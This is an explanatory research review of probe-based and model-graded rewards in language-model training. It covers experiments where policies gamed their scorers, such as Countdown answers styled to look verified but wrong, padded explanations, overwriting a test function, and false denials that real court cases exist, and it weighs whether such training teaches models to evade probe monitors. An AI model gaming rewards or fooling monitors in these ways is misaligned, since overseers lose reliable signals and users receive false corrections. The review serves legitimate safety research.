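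The number of claims stayed stable, but the policy could still have replaced checkable errors with claims that nobody can check. The results count only claims that Gemini marked as unsupported, and Gemini had a separate label for claims it could not settle. Such a shift would therefore have improved the published count just as correcting the errors would.

Nine of ten standard benchmark scores stayed within one point of the original model's. The exception was MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The drop is small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance because MMLU has thousands of questions. The mathematics result is hard to interpret because Google reports a score of 83.8 for the original model on MATH, while Prasad and colleagues measured 23.3. They attribute such gaps to differences in prompts and in how the software extracts answers. If their test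 misses most of the model's mathematical ability, it could also miss a change in that ability.

Training moved the policy's next-token probabilities further from the original model's on unsupported claims than on supported ones, as it should have. The difference was 24% to 31% according to the published averages, but the values varied widely between answers.

About 3% of answers with repairs in the text went badly wrong, typically after the policy mistakenly retracted something central to the question. In an answer about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues expect that a more capable base model and training on answers that already contain repairs would solve the problem. Their training never included such answers because the policy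 wrote each repair in a separate context.

### True claims that the probes flag

The classification probe sometimes flags a true claim, which the policy should then maintain. Before training, the policy maintained 29% to 44% of these claims, depending on the seed. After training, it maintained between 0% and 0.1%.

The reward rule explains this, because a repair could earn up to 0.95 and maintaining a claim earned nothing. Most flagged claims were false, so training gave the policy little incentive to maintain any of them. In one published example, an answer about contract law used an invented sculptor named Moreau as an illustration. The probe flagged the sentence in which Moreau refuses to finish a statue, and the policy added that no known sculptor of that name had made such a statue.

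However, the original model was poor at choosing which claims to maintain. It maintained 39.5% of the unsupported claims in the training data, about the same rate as for true claims. Even without training, the majority vote in best-of-32 sampling removes most decisions to maintain a claim, so the untrained model maintains only 2% to 4% of the true claims.

False alarms do limited damage at the chosen threshold. The trained policy challenges about 0.9 true claims per answer, compared with 0.7 for the untrained model, and the 58% figure already includes these errors. Lowering the threshold to catch more than 56% of false claims would make the problem worse, because every extra false alarm would turn a true statement into a false correction or a needless retraction. A reward for maintaining true claims might prevent this, but it would require a scorer that can identify the detector's mistakes.

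### One system as teacher and examiner

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels and graded the final results with the same prompts. If it regularly accepts some kind of bad repair, those repairs could count as improvements, as with Qwen2.5-72B in the work of Li and colleagues. The LessWrong essay argues that training against a model's internals is acceptable only if a measure unrelated to the training signal remains available to check the outcome. The essay lists this run as an acceptable example, but the run's main evaluation does not meet that standard.

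The 20 randomly chosen repairs in the paper give some idea of what Gemini accepts. Twelve are corrections, and all twelve begin with "actually, let me check that". The prompt suggests this opening, although the policy can't check anything. Ten of these corrections then claim that something, such as a study, a law or a book, doesn't exist, and add a replacement. This formula meets the judges' requirement for an explicit error and a specific alternative, but the correction is false when the thing does exist.

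Gemini graded seven of the twelve as fixed. At least five of those replace an invented detail with a general statement. In one case, the policy had named a perfumer who supposedly worked for the Brazilian company Natura. Its correction replaced the name with a statement that Natura relies on in-house teams and outside partners and has no single identifiable perfumer. Gemini's search found a prominent in-house perfumer at the company, but it judged the statement an acceptable description and graded the repair as fixed.

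A general statement is sometimes the best available correction, because when a model invents a study, there is no real one to cite in its place. "Fixed" can therefore mean anything from supplying the right fact to replacing a wrong one with a general statement. Human graders, or a verifier from another company, could have measured how much of the improvement depends on Gemini's standards.

### The cost of the run

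The estimate of $344,064 for Gemini over the first 300 updates, about 90 times the $3,818 for the probes, is the price of one web search request for each attempt:

32,768 attempts × 300 updates × $0.035 = $344,064

The Gemini estimate leaves out the price of text processing and the extra attempts that training discards, so the real bill would be higher. But someone paying for Gemini would also choose smaller batches, and its more accurate rewards might allow a shorter run. The probe figure is based on the logged time for calculating rewards, 12.43 hours on 128 H200 processors, at $2.40 per processor-hour. Prasad and colleagues give a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for all 360 updates in their announcement and do not explain the difference.

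Neither figure includes the cost of the verdicts used to train the probes. The paper doesn't report that cost, so the amounts in this table are rough estimates calculated for this report from the paper's counts and the same search price.

| Labelling task | Requests with web search | Estimated search cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying 4,973,769 claims, ten at a time, twice | 994,754 | $34,816 |
| Grading 513,823 corrections | 513,823 | $17,984 |
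| Grading 145,515 retractions | 145,515 | $5,093 |
| Total | 1,654,092 | $57,893 |

Adding the $3,818 brings the cost of the probe method to about $61,700. For a single run of 300 updates, Gemini's searches then cost 5.6 times as much, not 90 times. Like the paper's figure for Gemini, this estimate is low because it includes only searches. It also omits the cost of training the probes.

Labelling is a fixed cost, so the probes' cost advantage grows with use. Each update costs about $1,147 with Gemini and $13 with the probes, so the savings cover the cost of labelling after 51 updates. If a second run of the same length could reuse the probes, the cost ratio would rise to 10.5. But reuse has limits, because the probes read the activations of one model and were trained on repairs that the untrained version of that model wrote.

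The same $61,700 would have paid for about 54 updates with Gemini's own grades. After 60 updates with the probes, the policy was good at retracting claims but rarely fixed them, and its first drafts had as many errors as before training. Gemini's more accurate grades might have produced a better policy by that point, or they might have led to the same rapid early shift towards retractions.

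## Controlled experiments: when the learned score rises and the true result does not

Gemini supplied the labels for the Goodfire probes and also graded the trained policy, so any mistake it shared with the probes would have looked like an improvement. A task with an exact answer avoids this problem, because researchers can train a policy on a learned score, keep the exact result out of the reward, and compare it with the score at every step.

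### A probe that selects well and trains badly

The cleanest test of this kind is a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, June 2026). It used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A short program can check any answer, so the task doesn't need a probe, but we can use the program to measure exactly how far a probe's score is from the true result.

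Yeung and Ramaswamy took a Qwen2.5-0.5B policy already fine-tuned on Countdown and trained it for 100 steps with the program's verdict as the reward. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the token that ends the model's reasoning, just before it writes its equation. On 406 new puzzles, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the equation would be correct.

The probe worked well for choosing among finished answers. The model's first answer was correct on 54.9% of the puzzles. When the model wrote 16 answers to each puzzle and the probe picked one, the picked answer was correct on 67.0%.

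Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained for another 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward, starting once from the model already trained with the program and once from the fine-tuned model.

| Run | Probe's score | Program's score in training | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program-trained model, before | 0.45 | 0.57 | 55.0% |
| Program-trained model, after | 0.99 | 0.32 | 23.6% |
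| Fine-tuned model, before | 0.47 | 0.30 | 29.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, after | 0.99 | 0.17 | 7.3% |

The paper's headline falls of 25 and 22 points use different measures. The 25-point fall is in the program's score during training, which includes 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The 22-point fall is in accuracy on new puzzles, and the first run fell by 31 points on that measure.

The first run gave little early warning that the two scores would diverge. After 20 steps, the probe's score had risen to 0.56 and the program's score was still 0.58. By step 60, the probe's score was 0.95 and the program's was 0.39. In the second run, the scores were already far apart by step 20.

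### What the policy learned to write

The policy learned to write answers that looked like careful solutions. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven signs of a structured solution, including numbered steps, the phrase "step by step" and claims to have verified the result. Answers from the program-trained model had 2.0 of these signs on average, and answers with more signs were somewhat more likely to be correct (correlation 0.32). At the end of the second probe run, the average was 4.3, every answer had at least three, and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. One answer combined 62, 58, 89 and 68 into (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number once but equals 84 instead of the target of 25.

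The probe had apparently learned to recognise this style along with correctness, because the two were correlated in its training data. In the theory of answer-dependent errors, style is a feature that raises the score without making the answer more correct. Relying on style did little harm in selection, since all 16 candidates came from the kind of model that had produced the probe's training data. Reinforcement learning could change the mix of answers until style no longer predicted whether the arithmetic was correct.

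The probe's position may have made this easier. The probe read the end of the reasoning, so the equation that followed could not affect the reward. Goodfire's reward probes, by contrast, read the correction or retraction that they scored.

The activations also changed during training. The probe's inputs came from a separate copy of the model, but Yeung and Ramaswamy updated that copy to the policy's latest weights every round. They did not rescore the final answers with the original model's activations, so we can't tell how much of the probe's 0.99 came from the new text and how much from the new weights.

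These are two runs with one small model, one puzzle, one training method and one setting of the drift penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had an equally accurate probe (an AUROC of 0.974) and gained 8.6 points from selection, but Yeung and Ramaswamy did not train it on the probe's score. With a larger model, correct arithmetic might be an easier way to get a high score, or training might produce better imitations of correct arithmetic. Repeating the test would be cheap, since the two probe runs and their evaluations cost about $185. The project also tried safer ways to combine the probe with the program, which belong with the mixed designs discussed later.

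### Two graders of different accuracy

Training can raise a score without improving the true result, even when the scorer reads only text. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. A grader checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader considered met.

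Mahmoud and colleagues trained some policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and others with the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they compared both graders with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the vote on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

With the weaker grader, the reward rose steeply, but scores from the three reference models rose much less and levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test used only for the medical policies, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

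The average error rate understated the problem. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at criteria that the grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. All three reference models rejected 39% of these at the start of training and 65% at the end. For science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The figure also rose for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, when they were trained on medical questions with the weaker grader.

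Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made them about seven times as often. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that weren't in the answer, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. With only two graders, the experiment can't identify a safe level of agreement between 83% and 92%.

A stronger grader also couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined.

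Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no reference grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric, and the signal rises as it shrinks. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of when the reference models' scores peaked, while the reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. The signal might help a laboratory decide when to stop training, but four runs are not much evidence. The theoretical result of Moya and colleagues implies that no signal of this kind can work in every case, because it contains no independent information about which answers are correct.

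### Degraded checkers and an exact answer key

The reference models could be wrong, but Arunkumar and colleagues had an exact answer key in their experiments on explaining access decisions, so they could see which checker flaws did harm. Besides the sufficiency checker, which they used to train a policy that learned to cite unnecessary features, they tried checkers with quite different faults. The table shows the true score after 150 steps, which started at 0.731. Selection error is again the chance that the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher, and rows with two scores had two runs.

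| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer key | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Some related features merged | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
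| Each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Recall only, with no penalty for extra features | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.50 | 0.714 |

The judge is the closest match to a learned scorer. At the start of training it scored explanations too high, averaging 0.884 when the true average was 0.731. But it usually ranked two explanations correctly, and subtracting the group average from each score cancels a constant excess, so the policy did about as well as when it was trained with the exact key. This result comes from a single run.

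The recall-only checker had a selection error not much higher than the judge's, but its mistakes favoured citing more features, which the policy could easily do. The policy did so, and the checker's score on new cases reached 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692. The decision-only checker did harm by providing no learning signal on 137 of the 150 steps. Almost every answer stated the right decision, so on those steps all answers in a group received the same reward.

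A starting policy can also be too weak to exploit a flaw. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini from a starting score of 0.672, it scored only 0.017 lower with the sufficiency checker than with exact rewards. After more fine-tuning raised the starting score to 0.764, the gap was 0.087. A scorer that seems safe in a pilot with a weak policy could therefore fail with a stronger one.

A combined score can hide low precision. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their policies on access rules adapted from real software, where citing nearly every feature happened to earn a high combined score. The policy that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest combined score of any they tested, 0.779, although its precision tied for the lowest.

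Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied checkers that can confirm only one of two verdicts. For example, a failing test can confirm that a program has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. Suppose the policy gets a reward of b whenever it says "correct" and r for a bug report with a working counterexample, and its counterexamples work with probability p. Reporting a bug then has the higher expected reward if pr is greater than b. If p is 0.77 and b is 1, r has to exceed about 1.30. Across logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model mostly giving the verdict that can't be checked. But a large reward for bug reports also led to false ones, and at pr/b = 3, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

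### Probes as penalties during training

A probe can also reduce the reward for suspicious answers while another score rewards good ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B with ten random seeds per experiment. In one task, the policy wrote a one-paragraph biography. The reward combined correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supported), detail (the number of claims, up to 15) and general quality. Giving detail twice the weight of the other two led the policy to invent facts.

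Wong and colleagues tried to prevent this with two separate penalties, one from a probe trained on Obeso and colleagues' hallucination labels and one from a language model judge. The improved versions of both had lower thresholds and easier prompts. The improved judge was also a more capable model, and training with the improved probe dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them.

| Training | Detail | Correctness |
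|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Double weight on detail, no penalty | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Double weight, first probe | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Double weight, first judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Double weight, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |

A detail score of 0.96 means about 14 claims, of which only one or two were supported. The improved judge stopped the invented claims, while the probe hardly affected them. But the probe was a poor detector from the start, with an AUROC of 0.68 on these biographies. At the lower threshold, it caught 68% of the bad biographies in a test set and only about 30% of those that appeared during training. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a good probe would perform.

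A second task is a fairer test because one of its probes was accurate. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems, and a loophole let it replace the function that tested its code. Most policies exploited the loophole despite a penalty from a probe trained on other data. Wong and colleagues then trained a probe on outputs from three runs in which the policy had exploited the loophole, and this probe had an AUROC of 0.98. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, exploiting the loophole never became the dominant behavior.

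With seven new seeds, the accurate probe still suppressed the loophole, but its scores became less reliable. The probe read the policy's own activations, and by the end of training it scored the same text 0.32 lower on those activations than on the base model's. The three repeated runs showed no such gap.

Accuracy before training again did not predict the outcome. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly changing correct labels, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. The policy couldn't learn a pattern in random errors. Four language model judges performed similarly on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training.

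The way a probe combines tokens affected how it responded to longer answers. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found that probes using the last token, or the average over all tokens, were very sensitive to length and became unreliable as answers grew. Averaging dilutes local evidence, so if only one token signals a problem, its share of the average falls from 1/20 in a 20-token answer to 1/200 in a 200-token answer. Scoring each token separately also worked poorly for long answers. Wong and colleagues settled on attention probes and describe them as robust to length, but they give no figures for the comparison. The Countdown probe used a single token, whereas Goodfire's reward probes used attention over short repairs.

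### Why the Goodfire run may have gone better

The Goodfire policy improved on the available measure, the Countdown policy got worse, and the biography probe made almost no difference. The three experiments differ in many ways.

| | Countdown | Biographies | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve an arithmetic puzzle | Write a paragraph | Correct or retract one flagged claim |
| Role of the probe | Whole reward | Penalty or filter | Main part of the reward |
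| Activations | Copy of the latest policy | Current policy | Unchanged base model |
| Gating by other checks | None | None, but other scores in the reward | Readability, label and specificity |
| Penalty for drifting | Yes, at one weak setting | Yes, at the same setting | Yes, with the reference reset every 192 updates |
| Training length | 100 steps | 200 steps, 51,200 answers | 360 updates, 11.8 million attempts |
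| Measure of the truth | Exact program | Wikipedia check | The model that labelled the training data |

Wong and colleagues directly tested the effect of task difficulty in the programming environment. Without any penalty, the policy came to rely on the loophole in every run on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on the easy ones. Easier problems also reduced this behavior when a probe or judge supplied a penalty. These results support the suggestion that Goodfire's policy behaved well because retracting a claim was an easy, honest way to earn a reward. But in the biography task with a probe, easier prompts made the problem slightly worse, and nobody has varied the difficulty of Goodfire's task.

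**Frozen activations.** None of these studies trained the same policy once with live activations and once with frozen ones. In Wong and colleagues' programming runs, scores were lower on live activations than on frozen ones, which shows that freezing can matter. But freezing can't correct a probe that gives high scores to bad text. The policies in those runs were already exploiting the loophole before the live and frozen scores separated. The empty but orderly solutions in the Countdown runs might also have scored well on the original model's activations.

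**Gating.** Goodfire's judges rejected unreadable and vague repairs before the probe's score could count. This probably kept some bad repairs from earning a reward, but no experiment tested the same method without the judges. A readability check would not have rejected the wrong Countdown answers, which were readable.

**Penalty for drifting.** The Countdown project used only one setting for the penalty on drifting from the starting model. Evidence that a stronger penalty can help comes from a different task. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code with an added penalty from a deception probe, and obtained honest policies when both penalties were high enough. But in Wong and colleagues' programming task, doubling the weight of a penalty proportional to the probe's score led 40% of runs to degenerate into wrong answers. The two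 studies used different probes and environments, so their settings don't give a common safe range.

**Training length.** The Countdown score diverged from the true result within 60 steps, so keeping a run short does not guarantee safety. Goodfire's policy trained on far more samples, so its run probably did not end too early for a problem to appear. But steps are not comparable across experiments, because batch sizes, learning rates and how far each update moves the policy all differ. Wong and colleagues extended some programming runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes.

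The final measurement may also explain part of the contrast, because Gemini's grades are less reliable than those of an exact program.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many AI safety researchers want to use probes to detect deception or other hidden problems. The objection to using probes as rewards is that training could make them useless for this purpose. The post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2025 rule from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, which says that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the process that produced it or the technique used to inspect that process. His reason is that training on the inspection technique teaches the model to defeat it, so developers lose their view of the model when they most need it.

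Goodfire takes the opposite position. In *intentional design*, its own case for the approach, Goodfire expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, when a model has already formed most of its internal representations. It hopes developers can use those representations to guide what a model learns, and train it from feedback in ordinary language with fewer examples. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this approach, but its argument about frozen activations doesn't depend on that.

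One part of the dispute concerns how a probe's score enters the update. If the policy writes answer y with probability π(y) and the probe gives it the score s(y), the expected reward is the sum of π(y)s(y) over all answers. Its exact gradient has two parts:

Σ s(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇s(y)

The left-hand sum makes high-scoring answers more probable, while the right-hand sum changes the activations so that the same answers score higher. With frozen activations, the right-hand sum is zero because the policy's weights don't affect the score of a given text. With live activations, it generally isn't zero, but GRPO and similar methods leave it out because they treat each reward as a fixed number. Supporters conclude that such training doesn't directly push the policy to change its activations to raise the probe's score.

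Critics reply that a policy can learn to fool a probe even when no gradient passes through it. The same weights determine the text and the activations, so training that changes the text also changes the activations. Training also draws enough samples to find a probe's rare mistakes. The Countdown results support part of this reply, because accuracy collapsed even though no gradient passed through the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the policy as having "gradient access" to the probe, but they mean that the probe's score determined the updates.

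Supporters of training on internals can answer that scores based only on text can also be overoptimised. In the rubric experiment, GPT-4o-mini had no access to the policy's activations, yet its scores still diverged from those of the reference models. Supporters also set conditions for training on internals, such as a frozen probe, strong enough penalties and an independent measure that isn't used in training.

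The Goodfire run is limited evidence about whether a probe remains useful for monitoring. Its detection probe still worked on the trained policy, but that probe only selected which claims to repair, so training gave the policy no incentive to avoid detection. The reward probes are a more relevant test, and they also kept working on live activations, but the only evidence for this is Gemini's grades.

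Some evidence supports keeping a separate probe in reserve. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a linear probe that was fitted before reinforcement learning and played no part in the reward could still read the truth from the model's activations after the model had stopped reporting it. A reserve probe might be less reliable if another probe with similar training data had supplied the reward, since both could make the same mistakes. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, training against one language model judge lowered that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by between 30% and 34%.

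## Comparisons with and without external evidence: what a probe cannot know

The probe failed on Countdown even though the prompt contained everything needed to check an answer. A probe that judges facts may also need information that isn't in the text. The words of a biography don't settle whether Meitner died in 1968 or 1971, so the probe depends on what the language model learned from its own training data. If the activations don't contain the fact, training the probe on more of the verifier's verdicts can't supply it.

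### Four places where the deciding fact can lie

| Location of the fact | Example | What a probe can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Stored correctly in the model | The model has learned that Hahn received the Nobel Prize alone, but writes that Meitner shared it | A conflict between the claim and the stored fact |
| Stored wrongly | The model has learned to connect Barack Obama with Chicago, and writes that he was born there | Very little, because the error resembles a correct memory |
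| Absent, and the subject is unfamiliar | The model makes up a birthplace for an obscure person | That the claim is a guess |
| Outside the model and the text | The claim concerns a recent event, a private document or a program's output | How often similar claims were true in the probe's training data |

Probes do best when the model has stored the fact correctly. The model can still write something false, for instance by sampling an unlikely token, but its activations may show that the claim conflicts with the stored fact.

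When the model doesn't know a fact, the usefulness of detecting a guess depends on how many answers were plausible. A guess at someone's birthplace is almost certainly wrong, because thousands of towns were possible. A guess about whether that person is still alive will often be right, so detecting it gives little evidence about whether the claim is true.

Claims that depend on outside facts are the hardest for a probe to judge. If the policy writes that a certain player is the reigning world chess champion and the activations are frozen, the claim gets the same score after the player loses the title, even though the correct verdict has changed. Private documents cause the same problem across users. "The contract ends in March" can be true for one company and false for another, but if both send the model the same text, the activations are identical and the probe gives both the same score.

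The same claim can belong in different rows for different models, which may be why Obeso and colleagues' probes did worse on text from larger models.

### Real things that the policy denied

Prasad and colleagues published 20 randomly chosen repairs, including eight retractions. Gemini graded four of the retractions as correct and four as incorrect. In one graded correct, the policy had cited a 2018 article on flexible thermoelectric materials, with four authors, a journal, a volume and a page number. The article doesn't exist. In its retraction, the policy wrote that it wasn't familiar with the paper and that the reader should check the citation.

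The policy handled *Eisner v. Macomber* the same way, but this is a real and important US Supreme Court decision on whether stock dividends are taxable income. The policy had described the parties as a businessman named Sigmund Eisner and a company called Macomber Industries, and Gemini found that both descriptions were fabricated. Instead of withdrawing these details, the policy wrote that it didn't know the case and that the case didn't seem to exist in tax law.

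In a third answer, the policy named two early makers of surgical instruments, Listemann in Germany and Codman & Shurtleff in the United States. Its correction denied that either was a prominent manufacturer. Gemini found no trace of Listemann, but Codman & Shurtleff was a Boston company that made and sold surgical instruments from 1851 to 1900. Gemini graded the correction as a failure.

The policy also failed to recognise *Carlson v. Green*, another real Supreme Court case, and Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm. In a correction about the comedian Marc Maron, it rightly withdrew an invented memoir but added that he had never published a book, when he has published several.

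These examples look like unfamiliarity mistaken for falsehood. An invented article and an obscure instrument maker may produce similar activations because Gemma associates little with either name. The activations can accurately indicate that Gemma is unfamiliar with both, but they can't settle whether either exists if Gemma never learned enough about the subject.

The detector's flags were justified, because each original claim contained an error or, in the case of *Carlson v. Green*, was irrelevant to the user's question. The grades are for the policy's repairs, whose probe scores are not published. But each repair was selected from the policy's 32 attempts using the reward probes, so these denials scored higher than the other retractions or corrections available.

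Another explanation is that the policy could have described the cases correctly but denied them because training had rewarded it for expressing doubt about flagged claims. Asking the original Gemma what *Eisner v. Macomber* decided would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Do activations show truth or only recall?

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes can detect errors that a model has stored as if they were facts. They turned entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 of them correctly.

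Cheang and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by cause. They blocked attention (the mechanism that carries information from one token to later ones) between the subject's name and the end of the prompt, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the wrong answer depended on something the model had learned about the subject. They found 1,406 of these, which they called associated hallucinations. The other 7,381 were unassociated, meaning the model had mostly guessed without using the subject.

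The next step was to train detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives their AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B. The first three detectors are probes. The other two each use a single number, and the last one uses nothing from the model.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
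| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes detected guesses well and associated errors poorly. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 for guesses and 0.57 to 0.63 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A policy trained on these probes' scores could earn as much reward for a popular misconception as for a fact.

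Fine-tuning the model itself ran into the same limit, so the weakness isn't only due to the simplicity of the probes. Cheang and colleagues trained LaMA to refuse the prompts that had led to guesses and to keep its correct answers elsewhere. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to guesses, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate associated errors from correct answers. When they trained it to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of them.

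The sorting method accounts for part of the contrast in the table. Cheang and colleagues used attention to define the two groups, so we should expect a detector that reads attention to separate guesses from facts. They acknowledge this, and found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the network. Better probes may also be possible. Theirs were trained on only 2,000 examples, and the best one read the model's last layer, whereas Kossen and colleagues often got better results from middle layers.

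*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) takes a more optimistic view, reporting that a linear probe can separate truthful from hallucinated text in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, across four datasets. The best layers were in the middle of Llama and Mistral and somewhat later in Qwen. The two findings are compatible if most of the errors in those datasets were guesses, but one of the four, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Running the middle-layer probes on errors sorted by cause would be a fairer test than either study's.

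A probe can have a high overall AUROC and still do poorly on associated errors. About 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated. A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89. Even the Goodfire probe's 0.94 could be an average of 0.69 on a sixth of the errors and 0.99 on the others. Prasad and colleagues did not sort their claims by whether the errors were associated, so we don't know whether their probe has this weakness.

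### Famous, rare and recent subjects

Cheang and colleagues also divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, as a rough measure of how often each subject appears in training data. These are the shares of LLaMA's answers for the least and most viewed groups.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
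| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors make up about 1% of the errors on obscure subjects and 29% of those on famous ones. The errors probes miss are therefore concentrated in the subjects people ask about most.

For obscure subjects, a detector can do well by flagging every answer, because 95% of them are wrong. But it would also flag the 5% that are correct, so using it as a reward would penalize a policy that had learned something unusual. Page views alone reached an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated errors, not far below the probes, so much of what the probes detect may be how well known the subject is.

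That information doesn't help rank several answers about the same obscure physicist. But in a long answer, the policy could raise its score by filling the space with claims about better-known people and events. The share of true claims would rise too, but the reader would learn less about the physicist.

Page views don't measure how recent a fact is, and these experiments don't separate old facts from new ones. A new name will probably look unfamiliar to the model, so a probe would tend to flag true claims about it. A probe is also likely to miss outdated claims about famous subjects, because the model learned them as true and recalls them easily.

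### Giving the evidence to the probed model

One remedy is to put the evidence into the text that the probed model reads. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests this with answers that a language model wrote from retrieved documents. A second model, called the observer, reads the answer, and a linear probe on the observer's activations predicts whether the documents support it. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across observers, and they did better than the same observers did when asked directly.

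The arrangement resembles Goodfire's frozen copy, since the probe needs no access to the model that wrote the text. But here the probe measures whether the answer agrees with the supplied documents, so a claim copied faithfully from an outdated page should pass. The evidence comes mostly from one benchmark, RAGTruth, whose training and test data follow the same labelling rules. The paper notes that the probe may have learned those rules rather than how to recognise support in general. Each probe also works with only one observer, one layer and one numerical precision.

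A probe that reads evidence still needs a search to find it. Searching takes more than half of VeriFastScore's average time per answer, and replacing its language model with a probe would not reduce search time or fees. Searching once per question instead of once per answer would spread the time and fees over the whole group of answers, much as Li and colleagues did with their checklists. However, the policy's claims about anything outside the retrieved documents would then go unchecked.

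### An early comparison: FLAME

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had already used retrieved evidence in a training reward. Its factuality reward model split an answer into small facts, checked each against retrieved passages and returned the percentage that were correct. Before using it, Lin and colleagues ran a pilot study comparing two ways of bringing outside evidence into training.

The pilot trained Llama-2 7B on short biographies using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more probable and a rejected one less probable without calculating a reward for each new answer. In one version, the model wrote all the answers, and the FActScore verifier chose which to prefer. In the other, the same model wrote the preferred answers with a search tool and the rejected ones without it.

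| Model | Share of correct facts | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no retrieval | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Trained on its own answers, chosen by the verifier | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Trained to prefer answers written with retrieval | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The answers written with retrieval were much more accurate, but training the model to imitate them raised the number of wrong facts in its own answers by more than half. Lin and colleagues think the retrieval-based answers contained facts the model had never learned. It could copy their level of detail but had no search tool, so it made the details up.

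Outside evidence helped when the verifier used it to choose among answers the model could already write. Lin and colleagues built their full method on this principle. The method raised the FActScore of a 70-billion-parameter model by 5.6 points compared with standard training, and a GPT-4 judge still preferred the model's answers slightly more than half the time.

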